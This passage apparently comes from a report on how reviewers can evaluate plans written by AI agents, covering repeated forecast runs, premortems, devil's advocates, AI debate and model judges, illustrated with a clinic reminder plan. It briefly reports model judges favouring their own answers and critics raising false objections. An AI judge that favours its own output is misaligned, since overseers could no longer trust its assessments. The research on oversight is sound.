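To test the model's predictions, the researchers pooled 25 questions the model had named in advance with 25 from the comparisons, and counted how many groups contained questions from both lists. They then shuffled the labels showing which list each question came from and counted again. A group of one can never contain both kinds, and a group of two has about a 51% chance of containing both after a shuffle. If the two lists were random samples from the same pool of questions, the two counts should be about equal.

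| | Groups with questions from both lists | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Metaculus events | 39.9% | 70.9% |

The cruxes the model listed in advance therefore differed systematically from its actual disagreements. Three other model families showed a gap in the same direction on the basketball games. Taking the cruxes from one finished forecast worked better than asking for them in advance, but it still missed many of the disagreements in basketball.

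A low overlap doesn't mean the predicted questions were bad. Before one game, one of the model's predicted questions was whether free throws would be decisive, while its forecasts differed on whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Free throws may well matter more to the result. Asking the model for more specific questions reduced the gap by about a third, but only because the shuffled figure fell.

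Some of the gap may come from the models having different information. For the Metaculus events, the model that named cruxes in advance was given only the question, while the forecasts could use web searches. For basketball, it was given all three scouting reports on each team, but each forecast used only one of them. Two forecasts could therefore differ on a fact that one report left out, and a model given both reports would have no reason to treat that fact as uncertain.

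The matching is another weak point. Reber and colleagues checked the reranker against a language model's judgments on 2,000 pairs of questions, but only three of the pairs the model rated equivalent matched a predicted question with a discovered one. So the reranker's accuracy on the matches that decide the result is unknown. The size of the gap on Metaculus events is also uncertain because there are so few of them, and a second set of predictions changed the gap by about ten percentage points.

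Reber and colleagues conclude that repeated runs are unavoidable for high-stakes decisions, which goes further than their results support. They counted every crux equally, so the missed ones might have had little effect on the forecasts, and they did not test whether the discovered cruxes help anyone decide better. They also leave open how to apply the method to plans, which unlike forecasts don't end in a single probability. A reviewer might address this by asking for repeated forecasts of whether the clinic plan will bring missed appointments down to 12%.

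### Assumptions that every run shares

The comparison can't reveal an assumption that all the runs make. Reber and colleagues define a crux in a way that excludes such assumptions, so if every forecast had taken the same view of the airline's cash position, it would not count as a crux. That definition is reasonable for explaining why a model's forecasts vary, but a reviewer also needs to know what would happen if the shared view were wrong.

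Suppose the network asks for nine forecasts of its rate of missed appointments under the plan. They range from 11% to 16% and differ in their assumptions about how many patients forget and how soon staff will get used to overbooking. All nine rely on the phone numbers being correct, so none of the 36 pairwise comparisons reveals that assumption. The reviewer gets a long list of uncertainties and may think it covers everything important.

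More runs help only if a run has some chance of flagging the assumption as doubtful. If each run independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of nine runs will is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. With 30 runs, it is 79%. If the model never flags the phone numbers as doubtful, the chance stays at zero however many runs the network pays for.

Using several models may help find missing assumptions, but the models can have the same blind spots. In *CruxBench*, different models often proposed cruxes with similar meanings for the same market question. This is only weak evidence of shared blind spots, since the models had read the same articles. Premortem prompts, which ask a model to imagine that the plan has failed and explain why, may also reveal missing assumptions.

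The reviewer can also give the model information it lacked. If the clinics have sent texts before, the reviewer could add the record of failed deliveries to some runs and give the others only the plan. The runs with the record might forecast a smaller improvement, and that difference would direct the reviewer's attention to the phone numbers. But the reviewer would have to think of including the record, or include enough of the clinics' files that the record was among them.

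## Premortems and other ways of imagining failure

In a premortem, the people who know a plan assume that it has already failed and explain why. The exercise is meant to draw out what they know but haven't been asked about. For example, a receptionist at one of the clinics may already know that many of the phone numbers are wrong, but nobody has asked her. Gary Klein, the psychologist who studied fire commanders, devised the premortem more than 30 years ago, and organisations around the world now use it.

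### Klein's procedure

*The Pre-Mortem*, a handout from the US National Weather Service (NWS), summarises the version in one of Klein's books. Everyone reads the plan beforehand, and the session takes about an hour:

1. The leader looks into an imaginary crystal ball and announces that the plan has been a complete and embarrassing disaster. The crystal ball was too cheap to show why.
2. Each person spends three minutes writing down every reason for the failure they can think of.
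3. They take turns to read out one reason at a time until nobody has any left, while a facilitator writes them on a whiteboard.
4. The team deals with the two or three most serious reasons and arranges another meeting for the rest.
5. Every three or four months, the team rereads the list to see whether any of the problems are emerging.

McDermott (2023), who learned the premortem from Klein, writes that it can take less than half an hour. In her version, she asks participants for reasons for the imagined failure that are more specific than "budget" or "time", then ends by giving everyone two minutes to write down what they could do to make failure less likely.

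In a premortem, people write before they speak because they often keep their doubts to themselves. At a class in 2022, Klein showed the agenda and asked for comments, but nobody offered any. When he asked who had silently questioned it, hands went up. McDermott had noticed that the order of events was odd but assumed that Klein "must have a reason". Clinic staff may well assume the same of an AI agent.

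In *The premortem*, a short review of the research, Collins retells one of Klein's examples. A team was developing algorithms for military planners of air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had been silent until then said that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers turned out to know a shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention.

The management writers Koller and Lovallo recommend holding a premortem only after the decision to go ahead, to reduce risks and not to reopen it. They argue that this timing changes people's incentives, presumably because nobody has to worry about getting a colleague's project cancelled. A reviewer who has to accept or reject an agent's plan needs the answers before deciding. A reasonable compromise is to accept the plan provisionally, hold the premortem, and only then commit money.

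### A premortem on the clinic plan

Suppose the reviewer brings together a receptionist, a nurse and the person who runs the booking software. The reviewer tells them that a year has passed, patients are furious, and the rate of missed appointments has risen to 22%. They come up with five causes, and the reviewer turns each one into a check, a change or an accepted risk:

| Imagined cause | Response | What the reviewer does |
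|---|---|---|
| The texts went to old phone numbers | Check | Has a receptionist call 100 patients before approving the plan |
| Patients remembered but couldn't get time off work | Check | Asks patients who missed an appointment last month why they did |
| Too many patients turned up and waited for hours | Change | Reduces overbooking as attendance improves |
| Patients texted back to cancel and nobody read the replies | Change | Gives one receptionist the job of reading them |
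| A transport strike kept patients at home | Accepted risk | Goes ahead, and records any strike dates for when the results come in |

Checking a risk makes sense if the answer is available now and could change the decision. Changing the plan is better if the fix is so easy that checking isn't worth the trouble. The reviewer accepts a risk when the burden of guarding against it would outweigh the benefit.

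The third cause is easy to underestimate. Suppose the agent wants to book 12 patients into each session that has room for ten. If each patient independently has a 20% chance of staying away, more than ten will turn up at 27% of sessions. But the plan also aims to cut that chance to 12% with reminders, which would raise the share of overcrowded sessions to 57%. Reminders and overbooking each look sensible on their own, but overcrowding gets worse as the reminders become more effective. If the chance of staying away did fall to 12%, booking 11 patients instead of 12 would reduce the share of overcrowded sessions to 25%.

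### Does imagining failure produce better reasons?

Psychologists use the term prospective hindsight for explaining a future event as if it had already happened. People readily find reasons for an outcome once they know it, and a premortem makes use of this by having them imagine that a plan has failed and explain why.

In 1989, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. Certainty mattered more than whether the event was in the past or the future. Collins points out that the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons.

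Many accounts of premortems describe this as a gain in accuracy. According to Collins, Klein himself wrote in 2007 that prospective hindsight improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, a guide from the Alliance for Decision Education, misstates the result even further, as a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes. The study supports neither claim. If a team thinks of 13 causes instead of 10, the extra three might include the phone numbers or might all be far-fetched.

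Even the larger number of reasons that premortems produce may depend on the method they are compared with. Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared premortems with asking people to imagine the worst case. Among 72 people who evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. In a later experiment with 82 people and an unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. The kinds of reasons differed between the methods in both experiments, so a reviewer with enough time might benefit from using both.

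### Why lower confidence is not always better

Premortems also make people less sure that a plan will succeed. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, compared five conditions in which 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic. According to Collins, confidence fell about twice as far after a premortem as after listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

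Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, found a similar effect with 53 students and a university's plan to make everyone change their email password after a security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined that it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, a group premortem lowered confidence no more than one done alone. The sample is too small to show that the two are equally good, but a reviewer without a team has no strong reason to skip the exercise.

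McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* tells executives that premortems reduce teams' overconfidence more than other methods do, but these two experiments measured only confidence. To show that the students were overconfident, the researchers would have needed to know how likely the lockdown or the password change was to work. Part of the drop in confidence may itself be a bias, because people tend to see an outcome as more predictable once they have explained it.

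Suppose a plan would gain $100,000 if it succeeded and lose $100,000 if it failed, so it is worth accepting if its chance of success is above 50%. A reviewer puts the chance at 70%, holds a premortem, lowers the estimate to 45% and rejects the plan. The premortem has saved an expected $20,000 if the evidence supported a 40% chance, but has cost the same amount if the evidence supported 60%.

A premortem helps a reviewer tell good plans from poor ones only if it lowers confidence more in the poor ones. If it lowers confidence equally in both, the reviewer only becomes stricter, which does not necessarily help, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Neither of these experiments could test whether a premortem lowers confidence more in poor plans, because each used a single plan. A researcher could test it by giving reviewers many old plans whose results are known and having them do a premortem on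 half of the plans.

Lower confidence doesn't necessarily lead people to try to improve a plan either. *Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in all. Participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or solved anagrams. Some did a premortem, while others imagined success, imagined the result without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no imagining exercise. The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but it didn't make people more likely to take steps to improve their results, such as doing research or updating a prediction.

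They also blamed their imagined failures more often on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. At the clinics, causes like these would mostly become accepted risks, and the plan would stay the same. People may make fewer excuses for the failure of someone else's plan than for their own, but Gandhi and colleagues studied only people's own predictions and goals.

### Do premortems improve plans?

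Two experiments suggest that they can. In the first, which Collins describes, Gallop and Bischoff (2016) gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan for adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were creative and plausible, and proposed more effective changes.

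Those scores are expert opinions about a plan the teams never carried out. But the scenario came from a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at finding the rare, potentially catastrophic risks that the people running that project had missed. This is the best evidence that a premortem can help people find real problems, not just plausible ones. It comes from one project, though, and 101 people in teams of that size make only about ten teams per method.

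In the second experiment, teams carried out their plans. *Premortem light* (2016) reports on 48 students training as army officers at Michigan Tech, who completed six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used a short premortem for half the challenges and its usual way of evaluating plans for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, were less likely to get stuck on one approach, made fewer errors, and took no longer overall.

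Each team tried both methods, so differences in ability between teams can't explain the result. But the exercise was very different from a year-long plan, because the cadets had written the plans themselves, could see the obstacles, and found out almost at once whether they were right. A premortem that helps people notice a loose rope may not help them predict whether patients will keep their appointments.

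There is good evidence that premortems lower confidence, and reasonable evidence that they produce more reasons a plan might fail than asking what might go wrong. The evidence that they lead to better plans is encouraging but thin. A premortem takes an hour of a few people's time, so a reviewer can justify one even on this evidence, but shouldn't reject a plan just because people feel less confident in it afterwards.

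### Latent failures in a simulated kitchen

A language model can also imagine failures, but a model working alone has no colleagues who know of a problem and haven't mentioned it. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested whether imagining the consequences of each step helps models write better cooking plans.

They distinguish immediate failures from latent ones, a term from safety engineering. An immediate failure blocks a step, as when a robot tries to chop a lettuce that is still in the fridge. An example of a latent failure is a robot slicing raw chicken and then preparing a salad on the same unwashed board. Every step works, but the salad is unsafe. Some latent failures are also irreversible. A cook who forgot to salt the soup can still add salt, but nothing can remove the bacteria from the salad.

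In the clinic plan, outdated phone numbers would be a latent failure that staff could still correct in March. A patient who waits three hours at an overbooked clinic and moves to another doctor may never come back.

Lu and colleagues built a symbolic kitchen with fixed rules like those of Blocksworld, but with 77 actions and 262 objects. A program carries out a plan one step at a time and records any that break the rules. It also tracks what touches what, so that contamination can spread from chicken to cutting board to lettuce. At the end, it checks for contaminated, uncooked or unwashed food and for appliances left on.

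Six models each wrote plans for 100 dishes, which needed about 27 actions on average. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, produced only 17 plans without errors. That figure understates the models' foresight, because most of the flawed plans contained immediate failures, often trivial ones. For instance, the simulated cook can hold only one object at a time, but the plans repeatedly had it pick up an egg while it was holding a bowl.

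Latent failures were less common but still affected 29% to 56% of plans. Most often, the model failed to track how contamination spreads by contact. Models also left out precautions that recipes rarely mention, and did not include a step for turning off the oven once the food was ready.

When GPT-5.4 worked through the recipes one step at a time and was shown the result of each action, a method known as ReAct, immediate failures fell from 1.75 per plan to 0.06, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The feedback gave no sign of the latent failures, and Lu and colleagues suggest that the extra steps the model took to recover from errors gave it more opportunities to contaminate something.

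### Checking each step or correcting the finished plan

Lu and colleagues compared two prompts that work without feedback. One gave the finished plan back to the model with a checklist of common problems, including unsafe handling of raw meat and appliances left on, and asked for a corrected version. The other, a foresight prompt, told the model to predict what each step would change before writing it, look for hazards, and revise the step if it found any.

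The table shows how many of each model's 100 plans had a latent failure and how many had no errors at all:

| Model | Latent: no check | Latent: checklist | Latent: foresight | Error-free: no check | Error-free: checklist | Error-free: foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 | 14 | 17 | 13 | 35 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 16 | 20 | 11 | 44 | 52 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32 | 29 | 24 | 17 | 27 | 24 |
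| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48 | 42 | 35 | 1 | 2 | 26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 46 | 43 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 46 | 39 | 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that foresight substantially outperforms the checklist. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, that holds for errors in general, but slightly fewer plans had latent failures after the checklist than after foresight. Gaps of three or four plans in a hundred could easily be due to chance. These two models were also allowed more reasoning in the foresight runs than in the runs without a check, which may explain part of the improvement. The other four models had the same settings throughout, and each had two to seven fewer plans with latent failures after foresight than after the checklist.

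One round of correction barely helped DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, leaving them with one or two error-free plans in a hundred. The checklist reduced their latent failures, but mostly the ones that someone could have fixed later. The number of plans with an irreversible failure rose from 36 to 40 for DeepSeek and from 34 to 39 for Qwen, and stayed at 45 for Llama. Gemini produced more error-free plans after the checklist, but its average number of failures per plan rose from 2.47 to 3.01. Lu and colleagues suspect that weaker models can't criticise their own work reliably and make their plans worse when they try.

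A further test with GPT-5.4 tried the two parts of the foresight prompt separately and together. When the model only kept track of the state of the kitchen, immediate failures fell sharply but latent ones did not (1.13 per plan, compared with 1.11 without the prompt). When it only looked for hazards, latent failures halved to 0.55 per plan. Doing both reduced them to 0.34.

The hazard check gave examples, such as using the same cutting board for raw meat and vegetables. These examples and the checklist covered much the same failures as the program's final inspection. Models therefore did better when someone had told them roughly which failures to look for. As with a rubric, whoever writes such a prompt must already have thought of the failures.

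### Learning from past failures

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PreFlect*, took their list of errors from an agent's own record. They had the agent attempt 100 research questions three times each, and kept the 32 questions that it had sometimes answered correctly and sometimes not. A language model compared the successful and failed attempts and produced 68 diagnoses. After merging similar ones and dropping a category that was too narrow, the researchers had three types of planning error:

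- The agent settles on an answer without checking it against every condition in the question.
- It relies on search summaries without opening the pages, or misreads what the pages cover.
- It keeps using a tool that has already failed.

For example, one question was about an actor who appeared in the final six Harry Potter films. The agent chose Richard Griffiths, who was in the series but not in all six of those films.

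Before the agent carries out a new plan, a separate reviewer, running on the same model, compares the plan with the list and rewrites it if it finds a serious match. The agent can also ask for a new plan when it gets stuck, and the reviewer then checks that one too. Wang and colleagues tested the system on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of AI assistants that involves searching the web and reading files. With GPT-4.1, the results were:

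| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 46.1% |
| Original agent with general self-criticism | 49.7% |
| PreFlect without the list of errors | 50.3% |
| PreFlect without re-planning | 51.5% |
| Full PreFlect | 58.2% |

The full system solved 20 more tasks than the original agent and cost about 18% more to run. It also raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 50.3% to 59.4%, even though the list came from GPT-4.1's mistakes. This suggests that different models make some of the same planning errors, and that a record of one agent's failures may help in checking another's plans.

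A reviewer who must decide before a plan is carried out can't expect the full improvement, because much of it seems to depend on re-planning. The version without re-planning solved only nine more tasks than the original agent. The agent attempted each task once, so a difference of that size could be due to chance.

The reviewer in PreFlect also found serious errors in 74% of the updated plans. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of those plans would have succeeded anyway. Unnecessary objections do little harm if the agent just revises its plan. They matter more to an organisation deciding which plans to reject, because a reviewer that objects to about three-quarters of plans may be objecting to most of the good ones.

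Both studies had models look for errors that a plan might contain. Neither tested a premortem in Klein's sense, because neither told the model that the plan had already failed. The studies therefore don't show whether assuming failure helps a model come up with more or better reasons for it, as it may for people.

### When no rules can confirm an imagined failure

In the simulated kitchen, contamination follows written rules, so a program can check whether an imagined failure would occur. GAIA's tasks have known answers, and an agent can fail at dozens of similar ones in a day, which gives researchers many failures to learn from. A clinic or a market has no complete set of rules, and its failures take months to appear. A model can list 20 ways the clinic plan might fail, but no program can check which of them would occur.

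The reviewer can still verify some of them. Records can show whether the phone numbers are current, and a short calculation revealed the problem with overbooking. But the model might also suggest that patients will find the texts intrusive and stop booking appointments, which is plausible and can't be checked against the clinics' files. A small trial might settle the question, if the network is willing to wait for the results.

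Precautions against unconfirmed failures also cost money. A clinic network that guarded against all 20 imagined failures could easily spend more than its missed appointments cost. The kitchen program counts failures but not wasted steps, so it does not penalize a model for excessive precautions, such as having the cook wash its hands ten times.

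## Adversarial critique by people and by models

Besides holding a premortem, an organisation can assign one person or model, the critic, to find faults in a plan. The reviewer can then check whether each objection, such as "many patients book too late to get a reminder", is true and whether it matters. Nobody can check a score of 6 out of 10 this way, because it combines all the plan's strengths and weaknesses in one number.

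Finding faults in a plan and scoring it also take different abilities. A critic may spot the one fatal flaw in a plan without knowing whether the plan is better than most, while a judge who can rank a hundred plans fairly well may still miss that flaw.

The clinic network could arrange for criticism of its plan in several ways:

- A devil's advocate argues against the plan because someone has assigned the role. The manager might ask a nurse to attack the plan whatever she thinks of it.
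- A sincere dissenter really believes that the plan is wrong.
- In dialectical inquiry, the critic also proposes a counter-plan based on different assumptions. If patients stay away because of work and not because they forget, the counter-plan might offer evening appointments instead of reminders.
- In a debate, two models argue for opposite conclusions before a judge, who may be a person or another model.

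### What an appointed critic adds

Management researchers in the 1980s compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with a method in which managers base their decisions on analyses and proposals from their staff experts. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (Schwenk, 1984) calls this the expert approach. The clinic reviewer is in much the same position as those managers, with an AI agent in place of the staff.

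The early results conflicted. Schwenk (1990) later combined the experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not.

Some of this benefit may come from getting people to share what they know. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, each team member had a clue that the others lacked, and the team could identify the best of several options only by combining the clues. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed the options freely, but they also had more personal friction. That friction could reduce the benefit, since according to De Dreu and Weingart the benefit of disagreement fades as conflict becomes more intense.

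This evidence is useful because the task had a right answer. But the team already had all the information it needed, and a critic may help less when a plan depends on something that neither the team nor the critic knows.

It is less clear whether the critic should also propose a counter-plan. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, which includes a counter-plan, but took longer to write their plans. With so few groups, this is weak evidence for either method. Schweiger and colleagues also found signs that results depend on the order in which people receive the material, which casts doubt on how earlier experiments set up the comparison.

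### Does the critic have to mean it?

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that role-playing can reproduce the benefits of real disagreement. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes two experiments that varied only the critic's sincerity and kept the arguments the same.

In the first, which began in 1998, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation, and all of them initially favoured less than $150,000. The comments each participant saw from the other three were prewritten. In one condition, all three agreed with the participant. In the other two, one of them argued for a much higher sum, either as their own opinion or because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate.

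Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides fairly evenly. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position. Nemeth takes this as a sign that the role-play strengthened the opinion it was meant to test.

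*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then tested whether it would help if the group knew what the devil's advocate really thought. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the researchers typed the same scripted objections in every group. Some groups had a sincere dissenter. Others had a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown, known to be the opposite of the assigned one, or known to be the same.

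Only sincere dissent led participants to suggest more solutions afterwards, and their solutions were also more creative. A devil's advocate made no significant difference, even when everyone knew the advocate believed the argument.

Listeners have good reason to give more weight to a sincere objection, because it is evidence that someone has considered the plan and remains unconvinced, whereas an appointed advocate would have objected to any plan. But participants knew that the last kind of devil's advocate was unconvinced too, so this can't fully explain the result. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone who is playing a role because they can't change that person's mind.

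Neither experiment measured whether anyone made a better decision. Balanced thinking and a longer list of solutions may well help, but the clinic reviewer has to accept or reject a particular plan. So Nemeth's results are compatible with Schwenk's. A devil's advocate may be better than no critic, and a sincere dissenter may be better than a devil's advocate.

An experiment using a task with a right answer provides some evidence that sincere dissent is valuable. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose one of four job candidates, again with the decisive information split between the members. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups whose members started with different favourites did better, even when none of those favourites was the best candidate.

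Nemeth's scripts also ensured that the appointed critic argued as well as the sincere one. Outside the laboratory, appointed critics may try less hard. Business Standard's *Book Extract* argues that they have little to gain from pressing an unpopular case, and recommends giving roles to people with different knowledge instead. The clinic reviewer could privately ask several colleagues whether they would approve the plan, then ask someone who said no to explain why to the others.

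When a model is told to attack a plan, everyone who reads its objections knows that it was assigned to object. The reviewer could instead ask several fresh sessions whether the network should accept the plan, without hinting at an answer, and read the reasons from those that answer no. The number of refusals would then give the reviewer some information, which it wouldn't if every session had been told to object. It is still unknown whether people would take these objections more seriously, because Nemeth's experiments involved only human critics.

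### Why debate works less well for plans

The early experiments with models as critics used work that someone could check. In 2024, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that a model trained to criticise code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

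In debate, the critic argues against an opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who hadn't read the story chose between them. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time with a debate to read and 60% of the time without one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people also judged contested factual claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser.

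The researchers knew the right answer to each of these tasks. Debate can help a judge find that answer by narrowing the dispute. Two models might disagree about why a character left home, then about whether a letter had upset her, and finally about what one sentence in the story says. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a program marked which quotations were genuine, so a judge could settle a point like this without reading the rest of the story.

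Some disputes about a plan narrow in the same way. Suppose the clinic plan sends each reminder two days before the appointment. The critic objects that patients who book at short notice won't get one. The plan's defender replies that few patients book that late, and the critic answers that those patients account for 45% of missed appointments. The reviewer can check this figure in the booking records the same afternoon. If the critic is right, reminders can affect only 55% of missed appointments. Even if they prevent half of those, the missed-appointment rate will fall from 20% to 14.5%, still above the 12% target. The agent can then add a later reminder for patients who book at short notice.

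Now suppose the critic objects that patients will start ignoring the texts after a few months. The defender mentions another network where the improvement lasted two years, and the critic mentions one where it had faded by the summer. They then argue about which network is more similar to this one, since one had older patients and the other changed its booking system halfway through. By the end, the defender forecasts a rate of 12% and the critic forecasts 17%.

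The reviewer can't look up next year's attendance, so they have to choose between two forecasts and may well prefer the one with the better argument. In that case, the debate has tested only how strong each argument seemed. The reviewer still learns that the plan depends on a lasting effect, which may not have been stated in the plan.

The reading task also required one debater to defend a wrong answer, which gave the other an error to expose. When debaters disagree about the future, both may be honest and well informed, and if they run on the same model, they may have the same blind spots.

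### When the judge is a model

A model can also judge the debate, or score plans without a debate. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 compared model judges with people on research plans, research proposals, medical answers and business advice, which have no single correct version.

Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025), in *Idea2Plan*, had models turn research ideas into plans, then graded the plans using yes-or-no questions drawn from the published papers. To test the grading, two people marked 30 of the plans and a third settled their disagreements. All five model judges were lenient, more often crediting items that the people considered missing than overlooking items that were there. On average, the people disagreed with about 26% of the credits that GPT-5-mini gave and about 8% of those that GPT-5 gave.

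An organisation can correct for a judge that is equally lenient towards every plan by requiring a higher score, but it is harder to correct for one that favours some authors. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) looked for this favouritism in 70 one-page research proposals by student teams, some of which had worked with AI. Human reviewers gave the proposals written with AI and those written without it the same average score across six ratings, 3.605 out of 5. GPT-4.1, by then an old model, gave 3.90 to those written with AI and 3.76 to the others.

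This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The two kinds of team worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so GPT-4.1 may have preferred certain topics. The gap between its scores and the human ones was larger for proposals written with AI, but only with borderline significance (p = 0.059). Model judges also aren't all lenient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the proposals an average of 0.83 points lower than the human panel did.

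Chen and colleagues also show that a judge whose scores are close to the experts' may still be a poor guide to which plan is better. GPT-4.1's scores differed from the panel's average by 0.48 points, compared with 0.57 for an individual human reviewer. But it agreed with the panel on the best proposal for only 55% of the research questions, compared with 70% for an individual reviewer. Another model, Qwen 2.5 72B, gave scores nearly as close as a human reviewer's, but its rankings were almost unrelated to the panel's. A judge that gave every proposal an average score could also come close to the panel's scores without identifying the better proposals.

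Models may also favour their own work. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare answers to questions that other doctors had asked. The answers came from three general models and a specialised tool, OpenEvidence, and the physicians didn't know which system had written which answer. The three general models then judged the same pairs.

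Physicians rated GPT-5.5's answers lowest on all five criteria, including accuracy and usefulness. As a judge, GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, and its rankings of the four systems had an average correlation of −0.20 with the physicians' rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The correlations were 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8. Combining the three judges still gave a correlation of only −0.07. All three also tended to report larger differences between the systems than the physicians did.

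These correlations are rough because each ranking contains only four systems, so a single swap makes a large difference. Some of the apparent self-preference may also reflect a difference in how models and physicians judge length. GPT-5.5's answers were the shorter ones in 83% of its comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers higher for accuracy and completeness. OpenEvidence, whose tool ranked first, supplied the questions from its own platform and ran the surveys. This weakens the evidence for the tool's ranking more than the comparison between judges, since the model judges saw the same questions and answers as the physicians.

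### What agreement with experts is worth

A high correlation with human scores can make a judge look better than it is. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 experts wrote 413 business questions and graded six models' answers, with two experts grading each answer. Another model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, then graded the same answers. Its rankings agreed with an individual expert's more closely than two experts' rankings agreed with each other (0.48 against 0.35 for rankings based on overall scores).

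Yet the model judge exaggerated the differences between the systems. It gave the best system 4.54 out of 5, compared with the experts' 4.14, and the worst 2.72, compared with their 3.04. Arnal and colleagues, who work for the company Sovrano AI, attribute the high correlation to this exaggeration. That can't be the whole explanation, because stretching all the scores leaves their order unchanged.

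Noise in the experts' scores probably explains more of it. Two experts' scores for the same answer had a correlation of only 0.29. Suppose each score consists of a consensus, meaning the average that a very large group of experts would give, plus independent noise. Then

correlation of judge with one expert = correlation of judge with consensus × √0.29.

The square root of 0.29, the correlation between two experts, is about 0.54. A judge with a correlation of only 0.6 with the consensus would therefore have a correlation of 0.32 with an individual expert, which is higher than the correlation between two experts. When experts disagree this much, a judge can pass the test without being especially good.

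Even the consensus may be a poor guide to results. Suppose the experts' consensus has a correlation of 0.3 with how well plans turn out, and the judge has a correlation of 0.8 with the consensus. If the first figure is *a* and the second is *b*, the judge's correlation with results can lie anywhere between

*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) and *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)),

which here means between −0.33 and 0.81. The judge may have noticed something the experts missed, or it may systematically prefer plans that fail. Its agreement with the experts can't show which.

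None of the four studies followed a plan or piece of advice to its result. Huang and colleagues tested only whether judges could tell that a plan contained certain items. In *EuroExec*, answers written by experts passed 92% of the time, but the same experts had also written the grading checklists. In Si and colleagues' experiment, experts' early scores were mostly only weakly related to the later ones, so a model that copied the early scores perfectly would have predicted the later scores no better than the experts did.

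One reason to use models more as critics than as judges is that a reviewer can check a specific criticism. If a model points out that late bookings will get no reminder under a plan, someone still has to look at the records, but they don't have to trust the model's judgement.

### The cost of false objections

A critic told to find faults will usually find some, even in a good plan, as the model reviewer in *PreFlect* may have done. An organisation then has to spend time investigating false objections or risk rejecting good plans.

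Suppose an organisation receives 60 good plans and 40 poor ones. A good plan gains $100,000 on average and a poor one loses $100,000. The critic raises a serious objection to 36 of the poor plans (90%) and 42 of the good ones (70%). The reviewer could accept every plan, reject every plan that draws a serious objection, or check the objections first. Suppose checking confirms a serious problem in 27 of the poor plans and mistakenly does so for one in six of the good ones.

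| What the reviewer does | Good plans accepted | Poor plans accepted | Total expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every plan | 60 | 40 | $2.0 million |
| Rejects every plan with a serious objection | 18 | 4 | $1.4 million |
| Rejects a plan only if checking confirms the objection | 54 | 13 | $4.1 million |

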